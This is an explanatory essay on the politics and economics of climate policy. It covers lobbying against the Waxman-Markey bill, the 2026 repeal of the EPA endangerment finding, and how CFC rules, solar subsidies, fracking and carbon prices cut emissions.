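In 2025 the US government itself commissioned a report from five researchers known for doubting mainstream climate science. The Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, who had run a fracking company, chose them. The report, published in July, accepted that CO2 warms the planet but argued that the economic damage would be smaller than most people think and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited it in a proposal to repeal the endangerment finding. This 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten health and welfare is the legal basis for federal limits on those gases.

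Scientists including Andrew Dessler responded within weeks with a 450-page review, which found selective quotation, missing contrary evidence and basic errors, as Dessler (2026) recounts in *The Fix is Still In*. In September the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and "has stood the test of time", according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *National Academies of Science Report* (2025).

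In January 2026 a judge ruled that the Energy Department had broken a federal law requiring advisory committees to hold public meetings and keep open records. The group behind the report had met in secret at least 18 times, according to Smith (2026), in *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*. The government did not contest the merits of the case, and the department had disbanded the group before the ruling.

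Dessler calls the report "fossil-fuel propaganda". It served the interests of fossil-fuel companies, but there is no public evidence that they paid for it, and Wright wrote in its foreword that he had not controlled its conclusions. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program describes the repeal of the endangerment finding as largely unwanted by industry. This suggests that doubt companies once funded can gain political supporters who no longer need industry money to promote it.

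The EPA based its February 2026 repeal of the finding on its reading of the Clean Air Act. A footnote said the agency was "not relying" on the Energy Department's report, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report From Its Decision*. That month Florida's government, which wanted to curb local spending, cited the report to question the "so-called climate crisis" (Aton and Waldman 2026, *Florida DOGE embraces Trump’s disputed climate report*). In November one of the report's authors told Dessler that the group had prepared a revised version.

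## How organised industries stop a common rule

A company can avoid a common rule by lobbying lawmakers directly, without persuading anyone to doubt the science. The people who would benefit from the rule usually lobby much less. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

Suppose a rule would cost ten firms $100 million each and give 100 million people $50 each in cleaner air. In total, it would cost $1 billion and yield $5 billion in benefits. Suppose also that a $5 million lobbying campaign could raise or lower the rule's chances by 10 percentage points. Lowering the chance of a $100 million loss by 10 points is worth $10 million to each firm, twice the cost of the whole campaign. A campaign for the rule would be worth $500 million to the public and cost five cents per person. But each person's five cents would barely change the odds and would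 return that person about five-millionths of a cent on average, so only the firms have a financial reason to organise.

Olson's logic has limits, because voting takes little effort and some people give money to environmental groups on principle. A rule may also create a few large winners, such as makers of clean equipment, who have as much reason to lobby as the losers.

### The Waxman-Markey bill

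The United States came closest to a national limit on greenhouse gases with the American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, known as the Waxman-Markey bill. It would have used a shrinking supply of tradable permits to cut US emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050. The House passed the bill in the summer of 2009, but the Democrats withdrew it from the Senate a year later, when it was a few votes short of passing (Meng, *Political lobbying and climate policy*). Companies spent over $700 million lobbying on the bill, roughly 14% of all federal lobbying spending at the time.

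In 2019 the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated the effect of that money. Lobbying records showed which companies had lobbied on the bill and how much they had spent, but not which ones stood to gain or lose from it. To find out, Meng and Rode checked how each company's share price moved when the odds of the bill passing changed. They took those odds from a prediction market, where people bet on whether the bill would become law. If a contract that pays $1 on passage trades at 40 cents, the bettors think the chance of passage is about 40%.

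In an invented example, the contract rises from 40 to 50 cents, and an oil refiner's shares fall by 1% more than market movements would explain. If a 10-point rise in the bill's chances costs the refiner 1% of its value, certain passage would cost it about 10%, or $2 billion for a refiner worth $20 billion. One day's prices would be weak evidence, because other news also moves shares, but a pattern over many days is more informative. An earlier paper, Meng's *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy*, used the same method to estimate that the bill would have reduced the value of listed firms by $150 billion, with larger losses in carbon-intensive industries.

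Companies with more at stake spent more on lobbying, whether they expected to gain or lose from the bill. The expected losers included Marathon Oil, Ford, Boeing and Walmart, while the expected winners included General Electric and the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). The winners outspent the losers, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from the University of Chicago institute where Rode works. But the losers' lobbying did more to change the outcome. Meng and Rode put these results into a mathematical model of companies competing for political influence. They calculated that the bill would have had a 55% chance of becoming law without any lobbying, and that the two sides' combined lobbying reduced this to 42%.

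They put the expected social cost of that 13-point fall at $60 billion in 2018 dollars. Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying Against Key US Climate Regulation 'Cost Society $60 Billion,' Study Finds*, reports that they started from an estimate that the bill would have prevented $467 billion of climate damage worldwide. The world lost all of that benefit when the bill failed, and the calculation attributes 13% of the loss to lobbying. The University of Chicago's *Lessons Learned from the Last Major U.S. Climate Bill* describes the value used for a tonne of CO2 as conservative, and a higher value would raise the $60 billion proportionally.

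The 13-point estimate assumes that investors and bettors judged the bill roughly correctly, and that no other news regularly moved the odds and the share prices together. It also assumes that a company's stake shows what its lobbyists wanted, which is uncertain because an expected loser might have wanted free permits rather than the bill's defeat, and an expected winner might have wanted a larger share of them. The estimate leaves out private companies and advocacy groups, though listed firms did about 86% of the spending, according to Contrary Magazine's *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*.

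Meng and Rode also could not rule out the influence of other events, such as the BP oil spill, the rise of the conservative Tea Party movement and the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which ended the Democrats' 60-vote majority. The finding that lobbying hurt the bill is therefore more certain than the estimated size of the effect. Even if their estimate is right, the bill would have had a 45% chance of failing without any lobbying.

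### Why the losers lobbied more effectively

Meng and Rode suggested that the firms that stood to lose from the bill may have been better at organising, at working out how it would affect them, or at lobbying on related issues, but they didn't have the data to say which mattered most. Srivastav and Rafaty (2022), in *Political Strategies to Overcome Climate Policy Obstructionism*, point to the advantages fossil-fuel companies have because they are established. They already have money and political connections, they are a compact group, and existing laws suit them.

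Opponents of the bill also had an easier task. Supporters needed 60 of the 100 senators to end debate and hold a vote, so opponents needed only 41. Supporters also had to keep their coalition together through two chambers and many amendments, and the bill could have failed at any stage.

Competition may weaken the lobby for a common rule in another way. A coal company knows which mines a carbon price would make worthless. The profits from replacing coal will go partly to companies that don't exist yet, and competition among them will pass much of the gain to customers as lower prices. Those customers have only the weak reason to lobby that Olson described. This can't fully explain Waxman-Markey, since the expected winners spent at least as much on lobbying as the expected losers, but many of those winners were large, established companies.

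Meng and Rode proposed giving some of the permits for free to the companies most likely to fight the bill. Free permits reduce a firm's losses without removing its reason to cut emissions. In their model, targeting the permits this way made the bill more likely to pass. However, the government would give up money it could have raised by selling the permits, and other companies would learn that they could get free permits by opposing a bill.

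Waxman-Markey attracted an unusual amount of lobbying. A 2018 study by Brulle found that climate lobbying of Congress came to over $2 billion between 2000 and 2016, about 4% of all lobbying spending. Gabbatiss describes this as spending on climate issues in general, while Srivastav and Rafaty attribute all of it to opponents of climate policy. Gabbatiss's reading seems more likely, because companies that expected to gain from Waxman-Markey were among the biggest spenders on that bill. Fossil-fuel, transport and utility companies still spent about ten times as much as environmental groups and renewable-energy companies.

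If the two counts are comparable, about a third of the $2 billion spent on lobbying over 17 years went on one bill, Waxman-Markey. Even the full $2 billion is little more than 1% of the value that listed firms stood to lose from that bill alone.

### Companies that lobby for climate rules

Some companies support a common rule because it would increase their sales. General Electric, for example, made wind turbines and other equipment that power companies would have needed under Waxman-Markey.

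A rule can also help a company by raising its rivals' costs. Suppose coal-fired power stations set the price of electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour, and each megawatt-hour releases about a tonne of CO2. A carbon price of $20 a tonne would raise that price to about $70. A nuclear plant emits almost nothing as it runs, so its owner would collect the extra $20 without paying the carbon price. *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2020) reports that Exelon, a large owner of nuclear plants, and PG&E, which burned little coal, both broke with the US Chamber of Commerce over its conduct on climate change.

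Other companies support a weak rule to avoid a stronger one. Colgan and his co-authors interpret Exxon's backing for a modest carbon tax this way. Srivastav and Rafaty make a similar point about Europe, where carbon-intensive industries endorsed the European Union's permit market to avoid stricter regulation and negotiated large numbers of free permits. A weak rule can still reduce emissions, and a government can tighten it later, so this support has some value. But a company that backs a small carbon tax may spend just as much opposing a large one.

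### Whether free-riding between countries is the main obstacle

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2018) argue that conflict between winners and losers within each country explains governments' record on climate policy, without assuming that countries free-ride by waiting for others to act. Economists usually blame free-riding for weak climate policy. But Aklin and Mildenberger reviewed statistics, archives and interviews, and found that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, and whether or not a treaty exists to prevent free-riding.

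Saudi Arabia shows how the two explanations differ. A free-rider wants other countries to cut their emissions without cutting its own. Colgan, Green and Hale argue that Saudi Arabia wants no country to cut emissions, because any country's cuts reduce demand for oil. It has worked to weaken the scientific case for limiting warming to 1.5°C. A treaty that punished free-riders would not change its interest in preventing cuts.

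Colgan and colleagues describe climate politics as a struggle between the owners of two kinds of asset. Oil fields, coal mines and cattle farms cause warming and lose value when governments act to limit it, while coastal homes, fisheries and farms in dry places lose value if warming goes unchecked. They call this struggle "existential politics" when one side could entirely lose something vital to it. A company facing a slightly higher tax can bargain over the rate, but the owner of a coal mine that a rule would close has little to gain from compromise.

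The owner also can't avoid the loss by selling, because any buyer who expects the rule will offer very little. If someone does pay the full price, the mine's new owner has the same reason to fight the rule. Colgan and his co-authors cite an estimate that limiting warming to 2°C could make $4 trillion of fossil-fuel investments worthless.

Workers and towns can have as much at stake as shareholders. In Bełchatów, Poland, a coal mine and its power plants employ 8,000 people, and the rest of the city's 60,000 residents depend on them indirectly. Residents would have reason to vote against closing the mine even if no company lobbied them.

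A simple model from Srivastav and Rafaty shows how political power can defeat a popular rule. A politician chooses how strict to make climate policy so as to maximise

W = α[βC₁ + (1 − β)C₂] + (1 − α)[φB₁ + (1 − φ)B₂]

Here C₁ and C₂ are the welfare of citizens who support and oppose the policy, and B₁ and B₂ are the welfare of businesses that support and oppose it. The weight α measures citizens' influence relative to businesses', while β and φ measure the supporters' influence within each group.

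Suppose a stricter rule makes every supporter better off by 10 and every opponent worse off by 10. If β is 0.6, the citizens' term rises by 2. If φ is 0.3, the business term falls by 4. The politician will tighten the rule only if α is more than two-thirds, meaning that citizens have more than twice the influence of businesses. If growth in clean industry raises φ to 0.4, the business term falls by only 2, and α only has to be more than one-half, meaning that citizens have more influence than businesses. New industries can therefore make a rule politically possible even if public support stays the same.

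Governments that believe free-riding is the main problem will look for a treaty that makes each country's cuts conditional on the others'. If Aklin and Mildenberger are right, the more urgent task is to overcome opposition at home, by compensating the losers, building up the industries that would gain, or reducing companies' influence over lawmakers. Compensation has a long and uncomfortable history, which includes Britain's payments to slave owners when it abolished slavery. Compensation can also encourage delay, because owners who expect a better offer next year have a reason to refuse this year's.

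The domestic explanation persuasively identifies who blocks climate rules, but it doesn't rule out free-riding. Aklin and Mildenberger acknowledge that the two theories often predict the same events. The world's low average carbon price, for example, could result from countries waiting for one another, from powerful industries, or from both. Some governments worry about losing factories to countries with weaker rules, which is why the European Union designed a charge on carbon-intensive imports. The Global Climate Coalition appealed to the same worry when it told Americans that the Kyoto Protocol was "not global".

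Within countries, free-riding also discourages the many people threatened by warming from organising. Large investors can organise more easily. In 2017, institutions with $22 trillion in assets asked the G20 governments to keep supporting the Paris Agreement. Threatened industries therefore get their political power partly from their own wealth and partly from a collective-action problem among everyone else.

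### The repeal of the endangerment finding

After Waxman-Markey failed, the federal government regulated greenhouse gases under an older law, the Clean Air Act. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that these gases counted as air pollutants and told the EPA to decide whether they endangered the public. The EPA found in 2009 that they did. According to the law firm Van Ness Feldman, the agency used this endangerment finding to justify nearly all its mandatory limits on greenhouse gases, including those for vehicles, power plants, aircraft and methane from oil and gas operations.

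On 12 February 2026 the EPA repealed the finding, along with every federal greenhouse-gas standard for vehicles. In *What They Are Saying* (2026), the agency claimed this would save over $1.3 trillion. The repeal took effect on 20 April.

Business was much less united than the simple version of Olson's logic would predict. Chemnick, Cama and Lee (2025) reported in *Industry groups praise endangerment rollback, but they fret about lawsuits* that fossil-fuel and car-industry groups almost unanimously welcomed the end of the Biden administration's vehicle standards, but many worried about abolishing the endangerment finding itself. The positions in the table come mainly from comments that companies and trade groups sent to the EPA in September 2025, which InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks corporate lobbying on climate, compiled.

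| Company or group | Position on repealing the finding | What it asked for or feared |
|---|---|---|
| US Chamber of Commerce | Appeared to support it | An end to the vehicle standards, and no state rules in their place |
| Daimler Truck | Supported the whole proposal | Changes to the truck standards |
| National Federation of Independent Business | Supported the proposal | – |
| Alliance for Automotive Innovation | No clear position | Weaker vehicle standards that would last |
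| American Petroleum Institute | Warned against it on legal grounds | Repeal of the newest vehicle standards |
| National Association of Manufacturers | Opposed | Repeal of the 2024 vehicle standards only |
| Edison Electric Institute (power companies) | Urged caution | Predictable rules and new gas-fired plants |
| Honda | Strongly opposed | Feared long legal battles and a divided market |
| Airlines for America | Opposed | Feared for its members' investments and global competitiveness |
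| Tesla | Strongly opposed | Feared disruption and unlawful retroactive effects |

Nearly 60 companies and investors, including IKEA's US business and Michelin North America, also signed a joint letter defending the finding.

Many of the companies that objected wanted a weaker rule rather than no rule. A carmaker plans its models years ahead, and a standard that disappears under one president and returns under the next can ruin those plans. Ford told the EPA that abolishing standards was unlikely to give the company the stability it needed to invest. Companies also feared that states would then set differing rules of their own. Tesla had a more direct interest, because it sold only electric cars and earned money by selling surplus emissions credits to rivals.

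Oil companies had to consider lawsuits as well as sales. They defend themselves against suits such as Boulder's by arguing that emissions are a federal matter, and that argument relies partly on the Clean Air Act. If the Act gives the EPA no power to address climate change, plaintiffs can argue that it doesn't block their claims either.

In January 2026 the American Petroleum Institute's president said that it supported repealing the finding for vehicles but not for power plants and other stationary sources, according to Reuters' *US oil lobby group backs repeal of key climate rule for vehicles* (2026). This position protected both interests, because cleaner cars threaten petrol sales, while federal authority over power plants helps to preserve the legal defence. The US Chamber of Commerce asked the EPA to state that federal law would still block state climate rules and lawsuits. If the Chamber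 got everything it wanted, companies would face no federal or state limit on vehicle emissions and no liability.

After the EPA acted, some of the doubters moved towards its position. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents nearly every major carmaker except Tesla, issued a supportive statement, and in June it filed a brief opposing a request to suspend the repeal. Carmakers also had less clean investment to protect. Ford, General Motors and Stellantis had recently written off $52.1 billion of spending on electric vehicles, more than their combined 2024 profits of $34.1 billion, according to Safe Climate Campaign's *The First Casualty of Trump's Climate Action Repeal* (2026).

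This fits a theory by Colgan, Green and Hale, who argue that companies change their politics as their assets change in value. Colgan, Green and Hale had expected investment in electric cars to lead carmakers to support climate rules. Policy can also turn companies against such rules, because a government that withdraws its support for clean technology weakens the businesses that would have lobbied to restore that support.

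Lobbying alone doesn't explain the repeal. Much of industry had asked for an end to the vehicle standards and got it, but the administration also abolished the finding over the objections of several of the country's largest trade groups.

Seventeen health and environmental organisations sued to challenge the repeal on 18 February, and a coalition including 24 states, ten cities and five counties followed in March (Mondaq, *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*, 2026). The Zero Emission Transportation Association, whose members include electric-vehicle makers and power companies, is suing too. The court has allowed two fuel-industry groups to join the case to defend the repeal (Climate Litigation Database, *American Public Health Association v. EPA*, 2026). In October a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington refused young plaintiffs' request to suspend the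 repeal while the case continues (Lotshaw, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of GHG Endangerment Finding*, 2026).

The EPA argues that the Clean Air Act doesn't authorise vehicle standards meant to address global climate change. It relies partly on a 2022 ruling that agencies need clear permission from Congress to decide questions of major national importance. A sceptical legal scholar writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026) that the Supreme Court squarely rejected this reading in 2007 and rarely reverses its own interpretation of a law. His criticism carries extra weight because he would have preferred the EPA's reading and had drafted a brief for the libertarian Cato Institute arguing for it. But the Court's membership has changed considerably since 2007, and analysts quoted in Bloomberg Government's *EPA Endangerment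 Rollback Primed for Lengthy Legal Road Ahead* (2026) think the case is almost certain to reach it.

In September the EPA also repealed much of its 2024 rule on power plants' carbon emissions, mainly on technical and cost grounds, and proposed to remove the remaining limits using the same legal reasoning it had used for vehicles, according to Mondaq's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026). If the Supreme Court accepts that reasoning, a future president couldn't restore the limits without a new law from Congress. Under the Senate's present rules, 41 senators could again block that law.

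## What made harmful emissions fall where they fell

Harmful emissions have sometimes fallen a long way despite industry lobbying, and occasionally without any rule aimed at them. Competition contributed a lot to some of these falls, while others began only after a government changed the prices firms competed on.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying it. Manufacturers used these chemicals in aerosol cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026), CFCs drift through the lower atmosphere for decades without reacting, but ultraviolet light in the upper stratosphere breaks them apart, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone again and again. Each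 person who used a CFC hairspray therefore helped thin the ozone layer for everybody.

The American company DuPont owned nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, but argued that the science was still too uncertain to justify regulation. The company later said it had expected any ozone loss to be slow enough to leave time for more research.

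Customers acted against CFCs in aerosols before the federal government did. In 1975 the consumer-products company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and other big brands followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The federal government banned most aerosol uses three years later. But shoppers were less likely to check for CFCs in refrigerators or car air conditioners, and by the mid-1980s, growth in those uses and in foam had more than offset the decline in aerosols. European producers also kept selling CFCs for spray cans, and American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market.

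DuPont's scientists had identified possible substitutes for CFCs by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. In the early 1980s the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the likely ozone loss, the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped funding the research. Price competition was keeping the safer chemicals off the market. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

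In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont's scientists concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and an official responsible for the issue came to believe that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits. It also had commercial reasons, since CFCs had become a low-margin commodity, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few rivals could make them. Maxwell and Briscoe point out that this more profitable market could exist only if governments created it.

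In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed that rich countries would halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the century. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, and threatened to ban imports of goods those countries made with them. A country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers, so the treaty became harder to refuse as more countries joined, and eventually every country did.

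DuPont later told Congress that in 1988 it had voluntarily committed to phasing out CFCs, two years before governments did. It announced the phase-out within days of an international panel's report that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. But a treaty already bound DuPont's competitors, and the company's managers knew that the panel's findings would lead to tighter limits. The science probably affected the timing, while the treaty made the decision much less risky.

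Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, tested the claim by some economists and journalists that ozone was an easy case because substitutes were ready before the negotiations began. She tracked 14 potential substitutes in patents and scientific articles, and compared them with chemicals that had similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. After 1987, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% relative to the comparison group, and articles by 500%. A second statistical method gave smaller increases of 135% and 180%.

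Patenting of the substitutes climbed gradually over several years after countries signed the treaty, so companies were probably not hiding finished products, which they would have rushed to patent. Patenting also rose about as much for substitutes that weren't used in consumer goods, which suggests that pressure from shoppers was not the main cause. Chemists had known of the molecules for decades, but companies still had to test their toxicity and adapt them to thousands of machines. The substitutes were therefore cheap enough partly because the treaty had given companies a reason to develop them.

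Phasing out CFCs was still easier than addressing climate change in other ways. Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated production, and they expected to sell the replacements, whereas a coal company has no comparable product to sell in place of coal. CFCs also made up only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, so even a much more expensive coolant barely changed the refrigerator's price.

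Once the rule was in place, competition sped up the change. Many electronics companies that had used a CFC to clean circuit boards switched to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning, before DuPont could sell them a replacement. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely, and production fell by more than 80% within a decade of the original treaty.

Ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole. A 2022 assessment for the UN projected that the ozone layer would fully recover by about 2066 there and by 2040 over most of the world, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Weather makes progress hard to see in any one year. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade because of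 unusually strong polar winds. The 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals had still been at their peak, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

The treaty's main exemption covers ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that emissions from these uses are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions and space debris could delay it by up to a decade.

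### Solar panels and batteries

A rule made harmful CFCs harder to sell, whereas governments mainly paid people to make and buy solar power, an alternative to fossil fuels, until it was cheap.

The cost of many manufactured goods falls by a fairly constant percentage each time total output doubles. Economists call this a learning curve and write it as

C = C₀(Q/Q₀)^(−b)

where Q is everything produced so far and C₀ is the cost when output had reached Q₀. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). For solar panels b has been about 0.32, so the cost has fallen by about 20% per doubling. A panel that costs $1 per watt would cost 80 cents after one doubling, 64 cents after two and 11 cents after ten, by which time total output would be about 1,000 times larger.

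Solar panels cost roughly $100 per watt in the mid-1970s, in today's money, and about 10 cents by 2025. Battery packs for cars and power grids have also become much cheaper, falling from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 to an average of $108 in 2025, according to the research firm BloombergNEF. By contrast, *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way et al., 2022) found that coal, oil and gas cost about as much as they did 140 years ago, after inflation.

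Gregory Nemet's history *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019) shows that several countries helped make solar power cheap. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. The US government bought cells for satellites and paid for research after the 1973 oil crisis. Japan began subsidising panels on homes in 1994. From 2000, Germany guaranteed owners of new panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, far above the market price of electricity, and passed the cost on to electricity customers.

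Chinese entrepreneurs built factories to supply this new German market, often with imported equipment and, later, with cheap loans and land from local governments. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2022 that China had invested more than $50 billion in new panel factories since 2011, ten times as much as Europe. These factories competed so hard that buyers got most of the benefit. By 2024 the industry could make about twice as many panels as the world was installing. Reuters found that five of the largest Chinese manufacturers cut 87,000 jobs that year, nearly a third of their workforce. In April 2026 China ended a tax rebate on solar exports that had helped keep prices low for foreign buyers.

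In *Demanding Innovation* (2023), Todd Gerarden used a model of competition among solar panel makers to estimate the effect of subsidies to buyers. Between 2010 and 2015, the subsidies raised solar installations worldwide by 49%, before counting any effect on innovation. They also gave manufacturers a reason to invest in better panels, which then became available in every country. German electricity customers therefore helped pay for the cheap panels that Pakistani families now put on their roofs.

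Forecasters badly underestimated how fast solar costs would fall. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections for 2010 to 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but costs actually fell 15% a year. If the learning curves continue, replacing most fossil fuels by about 2050 would save the world trillions of dollars, even without counting the climate damage avoided.

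That forecast assumes that past trends continue. Cheap panels also don't shut down a coal plant by themselves. The owner has already paid to build the plant, so a new solar farm has to cost less in total than the plant's fuel and maintenance alone. It also has to supply power after sunset, which is why the fall in battery prices matters so much.

### Gas and coal in American power stations

American power stations emitted about 40% less CO2 in 2023 than in 2005, although Congress never passed a national limit. The main reason was fracking, which made natural gas cheap by releasing it from shale rock. Generating a megawatt-hour of electricity releases about a tonne of CO2 from coal and about 0.4 tonnes from gas, so power companies that switched from coal to gas to save money also cut their emissions.

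The US Energy Information Administration attributed about 60% of the emissions avoided between 2005 and 2019 to the switch from coal to gas, and most of the rest to wind, solar and other carbon-free sources. John Coglianese, Todd Gerarden and James Stock (2020) attributed 92% of the fall in US coal production between 2008 and 2016 to the price of gas relative to coal, and 6% to environmental regulation. *Can Coal Make a Comeback?* (2017), by Trevor Houser, Jason Bordoff and Peter Marsters, attributed 49% of the decline in coal use to cheap gas, 26% to weaker demand than expected and 18% to renewable energy.

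The gap between 92% and 49% comes partly from different starting points. Houser and his co-authors compared coal use with what forecasters had expected, so slow growth in electricity demand counts as a cause. In both studies, gas is the largest factor and federal regulation a small one. This is strong evidence that ordinary price competition can reduce a shared harm by accident. The US government also helped by funding early shale research and giving tax credits for unconventional gas from 1980. Wind and solar grew with the help of federal tax credits and state laws requiring utilities to buy renewable power.

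Leaks before the gas reaches a power station cancel some of the climate benefit. Natural gas is mostly methane, which traps much more heat than CO2 while it is in the atmosphere. Ramón Alvarez and colleagues estimated in 2018 that 2.3% of US gas production escaped, about 60% more than the EPA's figure. In 2024, Evan Sherwin and colleagues used aerial surveys of six producing regions and found that about 3% was escaping.

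A modern gas plant burns roughly 130 kg of methane per megawatt-hour, so a 2.3% leak adds about 3 kg. That warms the planet about as much as 90 kg of CO2 over a century, or 250 kg over 20 years. The saving from replacing coal therefore shrinks from 0.6 tonnes per megawatt-hour to about 0.5 measured over a century, or 0.35 over 20 years. Coal mines also leak methane, which somewhat favours gas in this comparison. At these average leak rates, gas still causes less warming than coal, but much more than wind, solar or nuclear power.

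A fall in emissions that depends on fuel prices can reverse when prices change. Gas became more expensive in 2025, and power companies, still responding to prices, burned more coal. Higher electricity demand and the return to coal raised US greenhouse gas emissions by the equivalent of 133 million tonnes of CO2, by far the largest increase of any country, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

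### Carbon prices

A carbon price affects the same choice between fuels. At $20 a tonne, it adds about $12 more to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal than to one from gas, which can decide which plant runs. Britain added its own charge to the European permit price in 2013, when coal still supplied over a third of its electricity, and closed its last coal power station in 2024. *Carbon pricing and power sector decarbonization* (Leroutier, 2022) estimated that the charge kept the power sector's annual emissions an average of 20% to 26% below what they would otherwise have been between 2013 and 2017.

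Britain's result is at the high end for carbon pricing. Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues combined 80 studies of 21 carbon-pricing schemes in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations on the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (2024). At least 17 of the schemes had reduced emissions, most of them with low carbon prices. The statistically significant reductions ranged from 5% to 21%.

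Emissions might have fallen for other reasons, such as a recession or cheaper gas, so the review excluded studies that only compared emissions before and after a carbon price began. It accepted only those that estimated what would have happened without the price, usually by tracking similar factories or regions that didn't pay it. Researchers and journals may also prefer to publish studies that find an effect. After correcting for this bias, the review found that emissions fell by 4% to 15%.

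The correction can't remove every kind of selection. Governments may introduce carbon prices where cuts are easiest, and dozens of existing schemes lack a proper evaluation. A comparison with firms that pay no carbon price can also exaggerate the benefit if customers switch to those firms and the emissions move with them.

Jonathan Colmer and colleagues looked for this problem among French manufacturers in the early years of the European Union's permit market in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (2025). Companies covered by the scheme cut their emissions by 14% to 16%, with no detectable loss of output and no sign of moving work to suppliers outside the scheme. They mainly invested in cleaner production. Like the makers of the $100 product, they could afford to cut emissions once their main competitors faced the same charge.

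Most climate policies have achieved less. Annika Stechemesser and colleagues, in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (2024), examined about 1,500 policies in 41 countries and found only 63 large falls in emissions. Many of the successes combined several measures, such as a carbon price with a subsidy or a ban. A new rule may therefore not cut emissions much, especially if the price is low or the exemptions are generous.

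### Whether innovation would have come anyway

In all these cases, emissions fell because the cleaner option became cheaper than the dirtier one, or because a rule restricted the dirtier one. Competition then spread the cleaner option quickly and led companies to find cheaper ways to produce it. Markets can sometimes bring about the price change largely by themselves, as they did with fracking. Governments played a much larger part in the cases of CFCs, solar panels and carbon prices.

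Defenders of markets can reply that the innovation would have arrived without policy, and batteries are a good example. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991 to power camcorders, and for years sales of phones and laptops paid for most of the improvements. Solar manufacturers also borrowed equipment and methods from the computer-chip industry. The learning curve doesn't prove that subsidies cut costs, because people also buy more of a product when it gets cheaper for other reasons.

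François Lafond and colleagues separated the two effects in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2022) by studying American weapons production in the Second World War, when the government ordered aircraft and ships because it needed them, not because they had become cheaper. About half of the fall in costs came from production experience, and the other half from a general trend that would have continued anyway. If solar power is similar, subsidies caused a large part of its fall in cost, but not all of it.

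The reply is much weaker for CFCs. DuPont could develop substitutes in a free market, but it dropped the research because no one would pay for them. Solar panels would more plausibly have become cheap without subsidies, but later. Suppose total production doubles every two years with subsidies and every four without them. Ten doublings would then take 40 years without subsidies instead of 20. General technical progress would shorten the delay, but CO2 released in the meantime would stay in the atmosphere.

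### Whether it came soon enough

Clean technology and climate policy have lowered the expected warming, but not by enough. In 2015, when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the UN Environment Programme projected 3°C to 3.5°C of warming by 2100. Its estimate under current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025. Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025) attributes that drop to the rapid spread of solar panels and electric vehicles in China and Europe. But 0.1°C of the drop came from a change in method, and the programme expected the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to cancel another 0.1°C, according to Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025).

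The estimate was still 2.8°C in October 2026. A month later, *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from the independent research group Climate Action Tracker, put warming under current policies at 2.7°C, up from 2.6°C the year before. The group thinks government action has essentially stalled for five years.

Clean sources supplied all the growth in global electricity use in 2025, according to LBC's *World faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action*, but meeting new demand leaves existing coal and gas plants running. Total greenhouse gas emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2025, almost the same as in 2024.

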